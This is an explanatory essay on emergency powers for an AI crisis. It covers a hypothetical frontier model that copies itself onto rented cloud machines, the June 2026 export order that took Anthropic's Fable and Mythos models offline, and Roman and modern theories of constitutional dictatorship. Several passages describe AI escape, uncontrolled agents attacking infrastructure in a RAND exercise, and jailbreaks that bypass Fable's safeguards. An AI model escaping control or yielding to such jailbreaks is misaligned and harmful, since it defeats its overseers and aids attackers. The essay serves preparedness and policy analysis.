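# Emergency powers for an AI crisis: constitutional devices for acting fast and handing the power back

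## What emergency powers are and what an AI crisis would ask of them

An emergency power lets the executive temporarily do what it could not lawfully do in normal conditions. The executive is the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the agencies they direct. Governments have used emergency powers to confine people to their homes, take over private property, put soldiers on the streets and issue decrees that would normally need a vote in the legislature. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). In early May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

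The usual argument for emergency powers is about timing. Emergencies are sudden and unexpected (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*), so existing laws may not cover them, and a legislature that has to deliberate cannot always respond fast enough. The executive therefore gets wider legal powers until the emergency passes or the legislature has had time to act.

Any arrangement of this kind must therefore let the government act in time and ensure that power returns to normal afterwards. These requirements conflict, because a check that stops a president from taking too much power may also delay an urgent response by hours.

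Governments have often failed to meet the second demand, which is to hand the power back. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount how Rafael Trujillo, newly president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and then ruled for decades. After the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, President Erdogan declared a state of emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to expand the powers of his own office. Comparing countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that the return to normal takes longer where an emergency gives the executive substantially more power. One would expect this if power is hard to give up, but some of the governments that gained the most power may also have faced the worst crises.

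Constitutional theorists have proposed devices to let a government act fast and then make it hand the power back: a temporary dictatorship under law, renewal votes that need ever larger majorities, expiry dates, and legislative approval after the fact. Others doubt that such devices work, or that they are needed.

### Who declares an emergency, and what sets it apart

In most countries one person, the head of state, can declare an emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, counts 129 of 159 emergency constitutions (81%) that gave the head of state this power in 2017, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half (56%) required another body to approve the declaration. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both parliamentary chambers and the Constitutional Council, but does not need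 their consent. In Spain the cabinet can declare a "state of alarm" for at most fifteen days, and only the lower house of parliament can extend it.

The US constitution, by contrast, gives the president no express emergency powers, so most of the president's emergency powers come from Congress. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a framework statute, an ordinary law passed in advance that sets the rules for declaring, reviewing and ending emergencies. Goitein explains that declaring an emergency gives the president access to standby powers in 137 statutory provisions, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities.

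A declaration also needs a ground. War or aggression appears as a ground in 49% of emergency constitutions, internal security in 39%, disaster in 38% and "general danger" in 26%. An AI system that nobody can switch off does not clearly fit any of these. A government would have to argue that it amounts to a disaster or a general danger, possibly in court while the system was still running.

Emergency powers differ from ordinary regulation mainly in being exceptional and temporary. In the standard European view, a government may declare an emergency only when its normal powers are not enough, and must end it as soon as they are enough again. Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) set out this view in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, writing as members of the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law.

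They concede that the line is unclear in practice, since many public health statutes already let officials impose quarantines without a declaration. But they warn against stretching ordinary laws to cover every conceivable crisis, because the result can be a permanent emergency that nobody declared. The same worry applies to AI shutdown laws like those legislators proposed in 2026. If an agency can close any data centre on any day under ordinary law, there is no declaration, so the power never has to end.

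The law of war governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It applies wherever hostilities exist, whether or not anyone has declared war, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* It does not cover riots or internal disturbances, according to *International humanitarian law*, a guide from RULAC, a project that classifies armed conflicts. It also does not determine which domestic official may order a company to turn off its servers. Bruce Ackerman argued in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that terrorist strikes fit neither the law of war nor the law of crime, and that the state of emergency should be a separate category. A runaway AI system seems to fit either body of law even less well, since there may be no enemy state to fight and no culprit to arrest.

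### The kinds of AI crisis and how fast they might move

Preparedness researchers mostly worry about three kinds of sudden AI crisis. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The second is a cyberattack that AI systems carry out or make much more powerful. The third is a biological attack by people who got the necessary knowledge from an AI model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on China's emergency system, notes that the Chinese standards committee TC260 also acknowledges loss of control and AI-aided weapons of mass destruction in a safety framework.

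Loss of control would probably build up slowly before it became acute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's line "gradually, and then suddenly" to describe it. The slow build-up is a problem for the law because someone has to decide when it has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The term "loss of control" already appears in a California statute and a European code of practice. But policymakers still lack a usable shared definition, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), so an emergency power triggered by "loss of control" would have no agreed starting point.

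A cyberattack could do its damage within hours, but identifying who is behind it may take longer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise run four times with groups that included current and former US officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round of the exercise, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew its source. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

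The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war that called for a military posture in the Pacific, but if a rogue AI had done it, the United States needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also doubted that a wide shutdown of the affected systems was feasible, and wished someone had written a plan beforehand. The game's designers chose the one-week delay, so the exercises are evidence about what officials would need, not about how quickly such a crisis would unfold.

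In a biological attack, AI would contribute mostly before anyone noticed, by helping the attackers design or make the agent. After the release, a contagious disease would take days to incubate, and the pattern of cases might not be clear for weeks. Governments have quarantine laws and health agencies for that stage, but these may not be enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the government's preparations did not account for the symptomless transmission of COVID-19.

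That example comes from Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), who tried to measure how far governments could improvise in each kind of crisis in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They built a library of scenarios in four classes, the three above plus "power concentration", and listed 65 capabilities a government might need. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off compute (the hardware and processing power used to train and run AI models). For each scenario, raters judged whether each capability was needed at all, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could field it, with no specific preparation, before things got worse.

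Loss of control had the highest share of cases, 62%, in which a government would need a capability that it could not improvise. The share was 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one could make the whole response fail.

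Those individual numbers deserve little weight. The team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each of those at most twice. It calls its collection of assessments "arguably underpowered". The ratings also assume a generically competent government, which not every country has. The ordering is still believable because states have spent decades building health agencies and cyber-defence centres, whereas Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

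The pilot also suggests a limit on what any legal device can achieve. A minister may have a valid power to shut down a set of machines but no way to find out which machines they are. Good law can remove delays caused by a lack of authority, but not those caused by a lack of engineers, contacts at the cloud companies, or a plan.

### The test case

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate their method with an event in which a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud machines. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers it would take to stop the model. With a little more detail, the same event makes a good test case for every emergency device.

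Suppose that the developer has discovered the escape and told the government. Nobody knows how many copies are running. The government wants three orders:

- Order A: a shutdown of the machines in question, within hours.
- Order B: powers to inspect cloud providers and compel information from them, for several weeks.
- Order C: a halt to all large training runs, the long computations that produce new frontier models, with no obvious end date.

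Order A is urgent because a running copy can make more copies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, so a legislature that took two days to convene might face a different problem by the time it voted. The order is also fairly easy to undo, since the providers can switch the machines back on. Other customers would lose service in the meantime, and some of those losses would be permanent, but they stay limited if the government knows which machines to shut down. If it does not, it has to shut down far more of them, and the RAND players' doubts about a wide shutdown apply. Either way, the order succeeds or fails quickly. Governments have already shown that they are willing to act this way. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two AI models offline.

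Order B leaves more time. Investigators would want to start while the providers' logs still exist, but a delay of a day or two would rarely ruin the investigation, and a legislature could plausibly vote within that time. Ending the inspections would not fully undo the order, because officials would still know what they had read in the records of companies and private customers. The inspections may also last longer than the planned several weeks. Finding no copies does not prove that none remain, so the government would have an honest reason to ask for another month, and perhaps another after that.

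Order C is aimed at the next model and does nothing about the one that has escaped. Large training runs commonly take weeks or months, so a few days of debate would do little harm unless a run was about to finish. The government can legally lift the halt and let training resume, but developers can't recover the lost time, which their competitors in countries without a halt will have used. A mistaken Order C could set an industry back a year, much longer than the afternoon that a mistaken Order A might disrupt.

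The halt also has no natural end, because the risk that a new model might escape too will be as good a reason for it next spring as it is today. Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve states of emergency for exceptional, short-term threats and exclude those that are endemic to modern societies and "can never be fully eradicated". If runaway models prove to be a lasting hazard of the technology, then on this view Order C belongs in ordinary legislation, passed at the usual speed.

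A government in a hurry might put all three orders into one declaration on the first morning, when the case for Order A is overwhelming and nobody wants to be seen arguing about the rest. Order C would then be treated as urgent even though it never was. To guard against this, Alivizatos and colleagues recommend that the government should have to show necessity when it declares the emergency, again when it activates a particular power, and again when it uses that power.

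## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On a Friday evening in June 2026, the US government made a company switch off its two most capable AI models. No model had escaped, and nobody declared an emergency. The episode is still probably the closest real example of Order A in the test case, and it shows which laws US officials use when they want to act fast.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The fear was that someone would "jailbreak" Fable, using unusual prompts to get round its safeguards, and so gain the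 abilities of Mythos.

A voluntary system for handling such risks had existed on paper for a week. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing before release. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

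Officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June, and at 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From that moment it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

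### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and that the government had learned of it. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as told by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Officials quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* added that the workaround gave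 access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model and that the company had dismissed their concerns.

A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

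Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has a stake in the results, but it named the models, and the government published no technical finding to counter them. On the Amazon report, the public evidence favors Anthropic.

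There is more evidence for the government's wider worry that Fable's safeguards might not hold. On 9 June Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team had a working jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and in two more days of testing extended it to some tasks in which the model uses software tools to take several malicious steps. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

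It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to act, because the two accounts contradict each other and rely largely on unnamed sources. Hostility between the Pentagon and the company also makes the motives hard to judge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order.

### How access came back, and on what terms

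The government relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed blocked, although it had the stronger safeguards.

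On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It also reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

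By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

The order therefore lasted eighteen days, which is short for an emergency measure, but it affected the industry for longer. On 26 June OpenAI, a rival developer, limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. At a House hearing that month, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), he answered that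 companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for testing new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing. That seems a fair description of the incentives, since the government gave back control of the two models but can still credibly threaten to act against future ones. No rule yet forbids releasing a model without approval.

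### Whether export law reaches a running model

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, which BIS administers, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

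The June letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This second provision is a poor fit for a ban on every foreigner in the world. The ban also covered employees in Canada of Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer.

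Rozenshtein considered three things the order might control:

- The weights, the numbers that make up the model. These are the clearest case of "technology", but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly hit foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- Dangerous outputs. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter was aimed at the models themselves and did not specify any such item.
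- Any use of the running model. Only this reading supports what the order did, and it has the weakest legal footing.

The last reading is questionable because a customer who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. BIS advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the power did not already exist.

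Commerce could answer that using a model can give away the technology behind it. In "distillation", a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a counter-example from ordinary software, where engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract capabilities from its models.

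Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but these objections make the order's reach doubtful. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge little time to rule.

Even a secure export power would do little in the test case. The June order worked because one company could shut the models down. In the test case, the escaped copies run on rented machines, which would keep running even if the developer were told to stop exporting.

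### Other statutes a president might try

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to bar some cloud services to Russia, so the act deals with remote services more directly than export law does. But the act's Berman Amendment forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Supreme Court has also held that the act does not authorize tariffs. If an American company's model escaped onto American machines, the president would first have to find a foreign interest to regulate.

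The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies domestically, but its purpose is to get industry to produce what national defence needs. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examines whether a president could use it to force developers to submit models for testing. Title I lets the government put its own contracts first, and Title III provides loans and grants for the production of critical goods. Neither lets the government order a company to stop doing something. Title VII resembles Order B in that it lets officials collect information from companies, even by inspecting their books and property, but its usual purpose is to find weak points in the industrial base. President Biden relied on the act for a 2023 order requiring developers to report on their safety tests, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The paper concludes that compulsory disclosure of a model does not fit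 neatly into any part of the act.

The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a literal off switch. Under Section 706 the president can close facilities for wire communication, or let the government take them over, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. In other national emergencies the equivalent power covers radio stations and devices. A rogue AI is hard to describe as a threat of war, and a data centre that runs AI models is not obviously a communications facility. Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. If a president did use the wartime power, it would lapse no later than six months after the war or threat ended, and Congress could stop it sooner.

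### What the June order left out

Fable had not failed any published standard. Officials had not said which abilities, or how bad a jailbreak, would justify a shutdown, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might also be shut down. The letter to Anthropic contained no specifics about the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (Krikorian) that there was no written finding and no way to contest the order's scope.

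The order also had no expiry date. Under the letter quoted by News Times (2026), the licence requirement applied "until further notice". An official told reporters on the first day that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps in a few weeks. But the letter was about foreign military intelligence, and when Lutnick lifted the controls he pointed to Anthropic's promises. There was no fixed test for lifting the controls, so the decision depended on what satisfied Lutnick.

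Congress never voted on the order. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, what criteria he would use to rescind the order, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, so the order lacked even the usual check within the executive branch. No independent body outside the executive had to review the order by any deadline.

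The government had a case for moving fast. Fable was already on sale to the public, and anyone who learned a serious jailbreak could have used it that night. Officials say they first asked for a voluntary pause. The British tests gave them grounds to doubt the safeguards, and the order was easy to reverse. The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it uses a fair statutory process.

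The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of an earlier version of Mythos, and more than 125 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials could reasonably have accepted that loss for a few days while they checked a frightening report.

Urgency does not explain the rest of the eighteen days, or the missing expiry date. A letter that lapses after a week takes no longer to write than one that runs until further notice. Lutnick could have shut the models down on the Friday and given written reasons the following week. He would then have had to persuade Congress or a judge to keep them offline.

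## Constitutional dictatorship: concentrated power for a fixed term

In June one cabinet member, Howard Lutnick, both imposed the order that took Anthropic's models offline and decided when to lift it. In an old republican tradition, one person may have to act alone in an emergency, but someone else should choose that person, and the law should fix in advance when the power ends. Theorists call this constitutional dictatorship, meaning concentrated power granted by law for a limited time to defend the existing constitution. The name refers to the Roman dictator, which was a lawful office long before the word came to mean a tyrant.

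### Why a free state might want one

The classic modern defence is Clinton Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which compares how Germany, France, Britain and the United States governed themselves through wars, revolts and depressions. Rossiter, an American political scientist, starts from the fact that free governments are slow by design. They divide power between branches, and often between national and local authorities, so that nobody can do much without persuading others. This protects people in ordinary times, but an invasion or a revolt may do its damage before enough people agree on a response.

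Leaders in a crisis tend to act whether or not the law allows it. At the start of the American Civil War, Lincoln enlarged the army and spent public money without authority, and openly told Congress so. Rossiter expected any president or prime minister to do the same if the state's survival seemed to depend on it. If he was right, a constitution without emergency powers will not stop power from concentrating in a crisis, and there will be no rules about who may start the emergency, what the power is for, or when it has to end.

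Rossiter's main evidence that a democracy can recover from constitutional dictatorship was the Second World War. The US government controlled prices, rationed goods and sent the army to seize a retail company, and the country was still a democracy afterwards. But his list of wartime measures also includes the forced removal of tens of thousands of American citizens, most of them of Japanese ancestry, from the Pacific coast. A democracy can survive an emergency and still do terrible things to some of its people, so emergency powers should be judged on more than whether the democracy survives.

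### How the Roman dictatorship worked

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. The tribunes, who protected the common people, could also block officials' acts. Rome was often at war, and so many vetoes could easily deadlock the government.

When the Senate, the council of leading citizens, thought the regular officials could not cope, it proposed appointing a dictator, and one of the consuls chose him. The consul could not choose himself, and neither his colleague nor the tribunes could veto the choice. A formal vote in an assembly gave the dictator his authority. According to Rossiter, the process rarely took more than two or three days, and the man chosen was nearly always a private citizen.

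The dictator could call every man in Rome into the army, whereas a consul needed the Senate's order to raise more than four legions. His decrees had the force of law while he held power, and originally he could execute people without appeal. But he also faced firm limits:

- His term was six months at most, and he had to resign earlier if he finished the job or if the consuls who had appointed him left office. There could be only one dictatorship in a year, so he could not renew it.
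- He needed the Senate's consent to take money from the treasury.
- He could not start an offensive war, judge private lawsuits or pass permanent laws.

The six-month limit suited the early Romans because they fought only in summer. It was also enforceable to some degree. In 363 BC, during a plague, a consul appointed Lucius Manlius Imperiosus dictator solely to drive a nail into a temple wall, a rite meant to calm the gods. Manlius treated the appointment as a military dictatorship, and the tribunes united against him and made him resign.

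### What the record of ninety dictators is worth

Modern lists of Roman dictatorships range from 86 to 90. Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2021) puts the number at 85 or more over three centuries. Only some of these tested whether Rome could give someone absolute power and get it back. About fifty of the dictators were appointed to fight wars and at least four to put down civil unrest, but some twenty had only to hold elections while the regular officials were away.

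The early cases are also doubtful. The story that Cincinnatus left his plough, beat the enemy and went home after sixteen days is partly legend. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* reports the historian Timothy Cornell's view that, of the five dictatorships credited to the general Camillus, only the first has a serious claim to be historical. Rossiter believed that no dictator ever exceeded the six-month limit, but later scholars have pointed to some who did.

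Even with these caveats, it is impressive that dozens of men commanded Rome's armies with almost no legal check and none used the office to overthrow the Republic. Poorer Romans had less reason to like the dictatorship. The patricians, Rome's hereditary upper class, used dictators against the plebeians more than once, and the popular party spent generations trying to weaken the office. By 300 BC citizens could appeal against a dictator's sentences, and by 200 BC the tribunes could veto his acts.

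The last dictator appointed for a war left office in 216 BC, and the last of any kind in 202 BC. By then Rome was fighting long wars overseas, for which a six-month term was too short. Wilson's earlier dissertation, *The Needed Man* (2017), describes how promagistrates, commanders who acted with the powers of a regular office, took over the dictators' work without a comparable duty to step down. In later crises at home, the Senate told the sitting consuls to see that the state came to no harm. That was quicker than appointing a dictator, but it gave the extra power to people who were already in charge.

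Sulla revived the title of dictator in 82 BC, 120 years after its last regular holder, and Caesar took it a generation later. The old title made their power look legal, but neither man accepted an outside limit on his term. Sulla eventually resigned by choice, while Caesar became dictator for life shortly before his murder in 44 BC. Both had already won civil wars with armies loyal to them, so a six-month limit would not have stopped them.

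### Machiavelli, Rousseau and the American founders

Machiavelli, writing in the 1510s, thought the dictatorship was one of the institutions to which Rome owed most. His best argument was that if a republic has no lawful way to meet an emergency, good leaders will break the law for good reasons, and people will get used to it. Bad leaders will then give the same reasons for breaking it themselves. He concluded that a republic should provide a legal remedy for every emergency in advance.

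Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the people's first wish is for the state not to perish, and he doubted that anyone could foresee every emergency. But he would suspend the laws only when the country's existence was at stake. Spinoza had already rejected the office of dictator because he thought even a brief return to one-man rule was more dangerous than useful.

Americans tried constitutional dictatorship during the Revolutionary War, nationally and in the states. Adam Lebovitz's *Dictatorship in the American Founding* argues that the country's leading statesmen then kept it out of the Constitution mainly because they thought it ill-suited to modern statecraft, rather than because they feared concentrated power.

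### Rossiter's eleven criteria

Rossiter did not propose to bring the Roman office back. He used it as a standard, and drew up eleven criteria for judging any emergency government. Three of them apply at the start:

1. The emergency power must be necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. The people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide to create it.
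3. There must be specific provision for ending it.

Four apply while the emergency lasts:

4. Every use of the power must have a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. The government must not override any right or procedure more than the particular crisis requires.
6. The measures must not be permanent in character or effect.
7. The people running the emergency government should represent everyone with an interest in defending the constitution, which in practice usually means a coalition.

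The last four apply at the end:

8. Officials must answer afterwards for what they did.
9. The people who hold the power must not be the ones who decide when it ends.
10. The power must not outlast the crisis.
11. The country must return as nearly as possible to the way it was governed before.

Separate tests for the start and the end are useful because emergency rule can be justified when it begins and still go wrong later. The governor of Hawaii declared martial law on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Rossiter thought reasonable. Martial law did not fully end until October 1944, more than two years after the Battle of Midway had made an invasion unlikely. In February 1946 the Supreme Court held that the islands' military courts had lacked jurisdiction over two civilians they had imprisoned.

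Rossiter did not always follow his own criteria. He criticised laws that let the US president declare an emergency and then use the powers that come with it. Yet he wanted to leave the president's "inherent" emergency power alone, even where using it meant acting unconstitutionally in extreme danger. That position is hard to reconcile with his demand for a legal basis, and it risks setting the bad precedents that worried Machiavelli.

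He hesitated because an emergency clause can make emergencies too easy to declare, as he thought had happened in Germany before 1933. Brandon Johnson's *Executives in Crisis* (2020) goes further and argues from German, French and Indian experience that such clauses invite executives to overreach. Johnson chose those three countries because emergency powers had helped a dictatorial regime into power in each, at least temporarily, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Johnson also concedes that the American alternative relies heavily on presidents respecting informal limits.

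### Who declares the emergency and who gets the power

The second criterion, which separates the person who declares an emergency from the person who wields the power, is probably the most useful lesson from Rome. A president who gains power by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one too readily. Roman senators and consuls lost power when they called for a dictator, so they had a reason to wait until they needed one. Rossiter cites the political scientist Carl Friedrich's suggestion that there might have been no emergency in 1933 if Franklin Roosevelt had had to hand the new powers to somebody else.

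The body that declares the emergency must be independent of the one that uses the powers. A legislature can declare the emergency and leave the executive to act, as under the French "state of siege". But if the prime minister's party controls the legislature and votes as a bloc, the same people effectively make both decisions.

Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010), an article that shares Rossiter's title, argues that the United States has kept the concentrated power and lost much of the Roman structure. They define a constitutional dictatorship as a system that lets a person or institution make binding rules and apply them to particular cases without timely legal checks. This definition requires neither a time limit nor a protective purpose, so it covers far more than Rossiter's ideal. Usually, the president announces a crisis and Congress grants new powers,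 which it seldom repeals. A later president may then use them for something quite different.

Levinson and Balkin call the result "distributed dictatorships", in which many officials each hold largely unreviewable power in their own field. Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control's power to impose quarantines. Lutnick's June letter fits the description well, since it took effect without any timely check from a court.

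Levinson and Balkin would keep such powers but have a country decide beforehand how to structure them, in a way that preserves republican government. They argue that this is possible even though nobody can predict each emergency. They single out two Roman features, the time limit and the separation between declaring an emergency and wielding the power. Levinson's *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution* (2020) returns to that separation and calls the American version deficient because presidents declare the emergencies that enlarge their own power.

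### Whether a modern state can change leaders in a crisis

Bruce Ackerman objects to the Roman model because he thinks a modern state cannot swap leaders in the middle of a crisis. A Roman dictator took over an army and a city, but a newcomer to the White House would have to take over dozens of agencies and several alliances during the emergency. *The Emergency Constitution* also stresses that a government has to show frightened citizens it is acting effectively, and a sudden change of leader might frighten them more.

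This goes too far as a general claim. Britain changed prime ministers during both world wars, in December 1916 and May 1940. But parliamentary systems are built to allow this, and the new prime ministers were ordinary successors with no duty to step down after six months. An American president normally stays until the next election. Levinson has suggested that the United States consider adding a vote of no confidence, but even that would be far too slow for a crisis measured in hours.

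A better reply is to leave the president in place and give the emergency power to a different official. *Taking Pandemic and Military Powers Away from the President*, an essay written during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues for giving key powers to officers such as the health secretary or the director of the Centers for Disease Control. For an AI crisis, the official could have the power to order cloud providers to isolate particular machines, and no other power. The official would already have engineers and contacts at the companies when the crisis began.

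This would create one more of Levinson and Balkin's distributed dictators, so the official should not be able to declare the emergency or extend it. The president could still pressure the official, or perhaps dismiss them, though a dismissal would at least be hard to hide. The official would lack the Roman dictator's command over the whole state, but that seems a good trade for most AI emergencies, because the government needs a few specific things done very quickly.

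### The three test orders

Order A, the shutdown of the machines running the escaped model, does well on most of Rossiter's criteria. It is necessary if the copies are spreading and the government knows roughly where they are. It is also easy to reverse and can lapse after a week. The hard part is getting someone other than the official who will use the power to declare the emergency in time, since even the Romans needed two or three days. A country would have to appoint that official in advance and keep a small group, perhaps senior legislators from both parties, on call to activate the power. The official could answer for any mistakes afterwards.

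Order B, the power to inspect cloud providers and demand information, can pass if the law adds conditions. Investigators who find nothing have an honest reason to ask for more time, so someone else should decide whether the inspections continue. The inspections also leave officials holding private records, which fits poorly with the rule against permanent effects. The law could require officials to destroy any records they do not need for a prosecution or for tracing the copies.

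Order C, the halt to all large training runs, fails. A legislature could meet the letter of the third criterion by writing in an expiry date, but the date would be arbitrary because future models would still pose a risk when it arrived. The crisis would have no end point at which to lift the halt, and there would be no earlier normal state to restore.

William Quirk saw the same problem in the "war on terror" when he introduced a reissue of Rossiter's book in November 2001. He pointed out that most of the criteria cannot be met in an open-ended emergency. Rossiter did allow lasting measures if they were indispensable to ending the crisis at hand and the people or the legislature eventually approved them. His example was Lincoln's emancipation of the slaves. Order C does not qualify because it would not help end the crisis.

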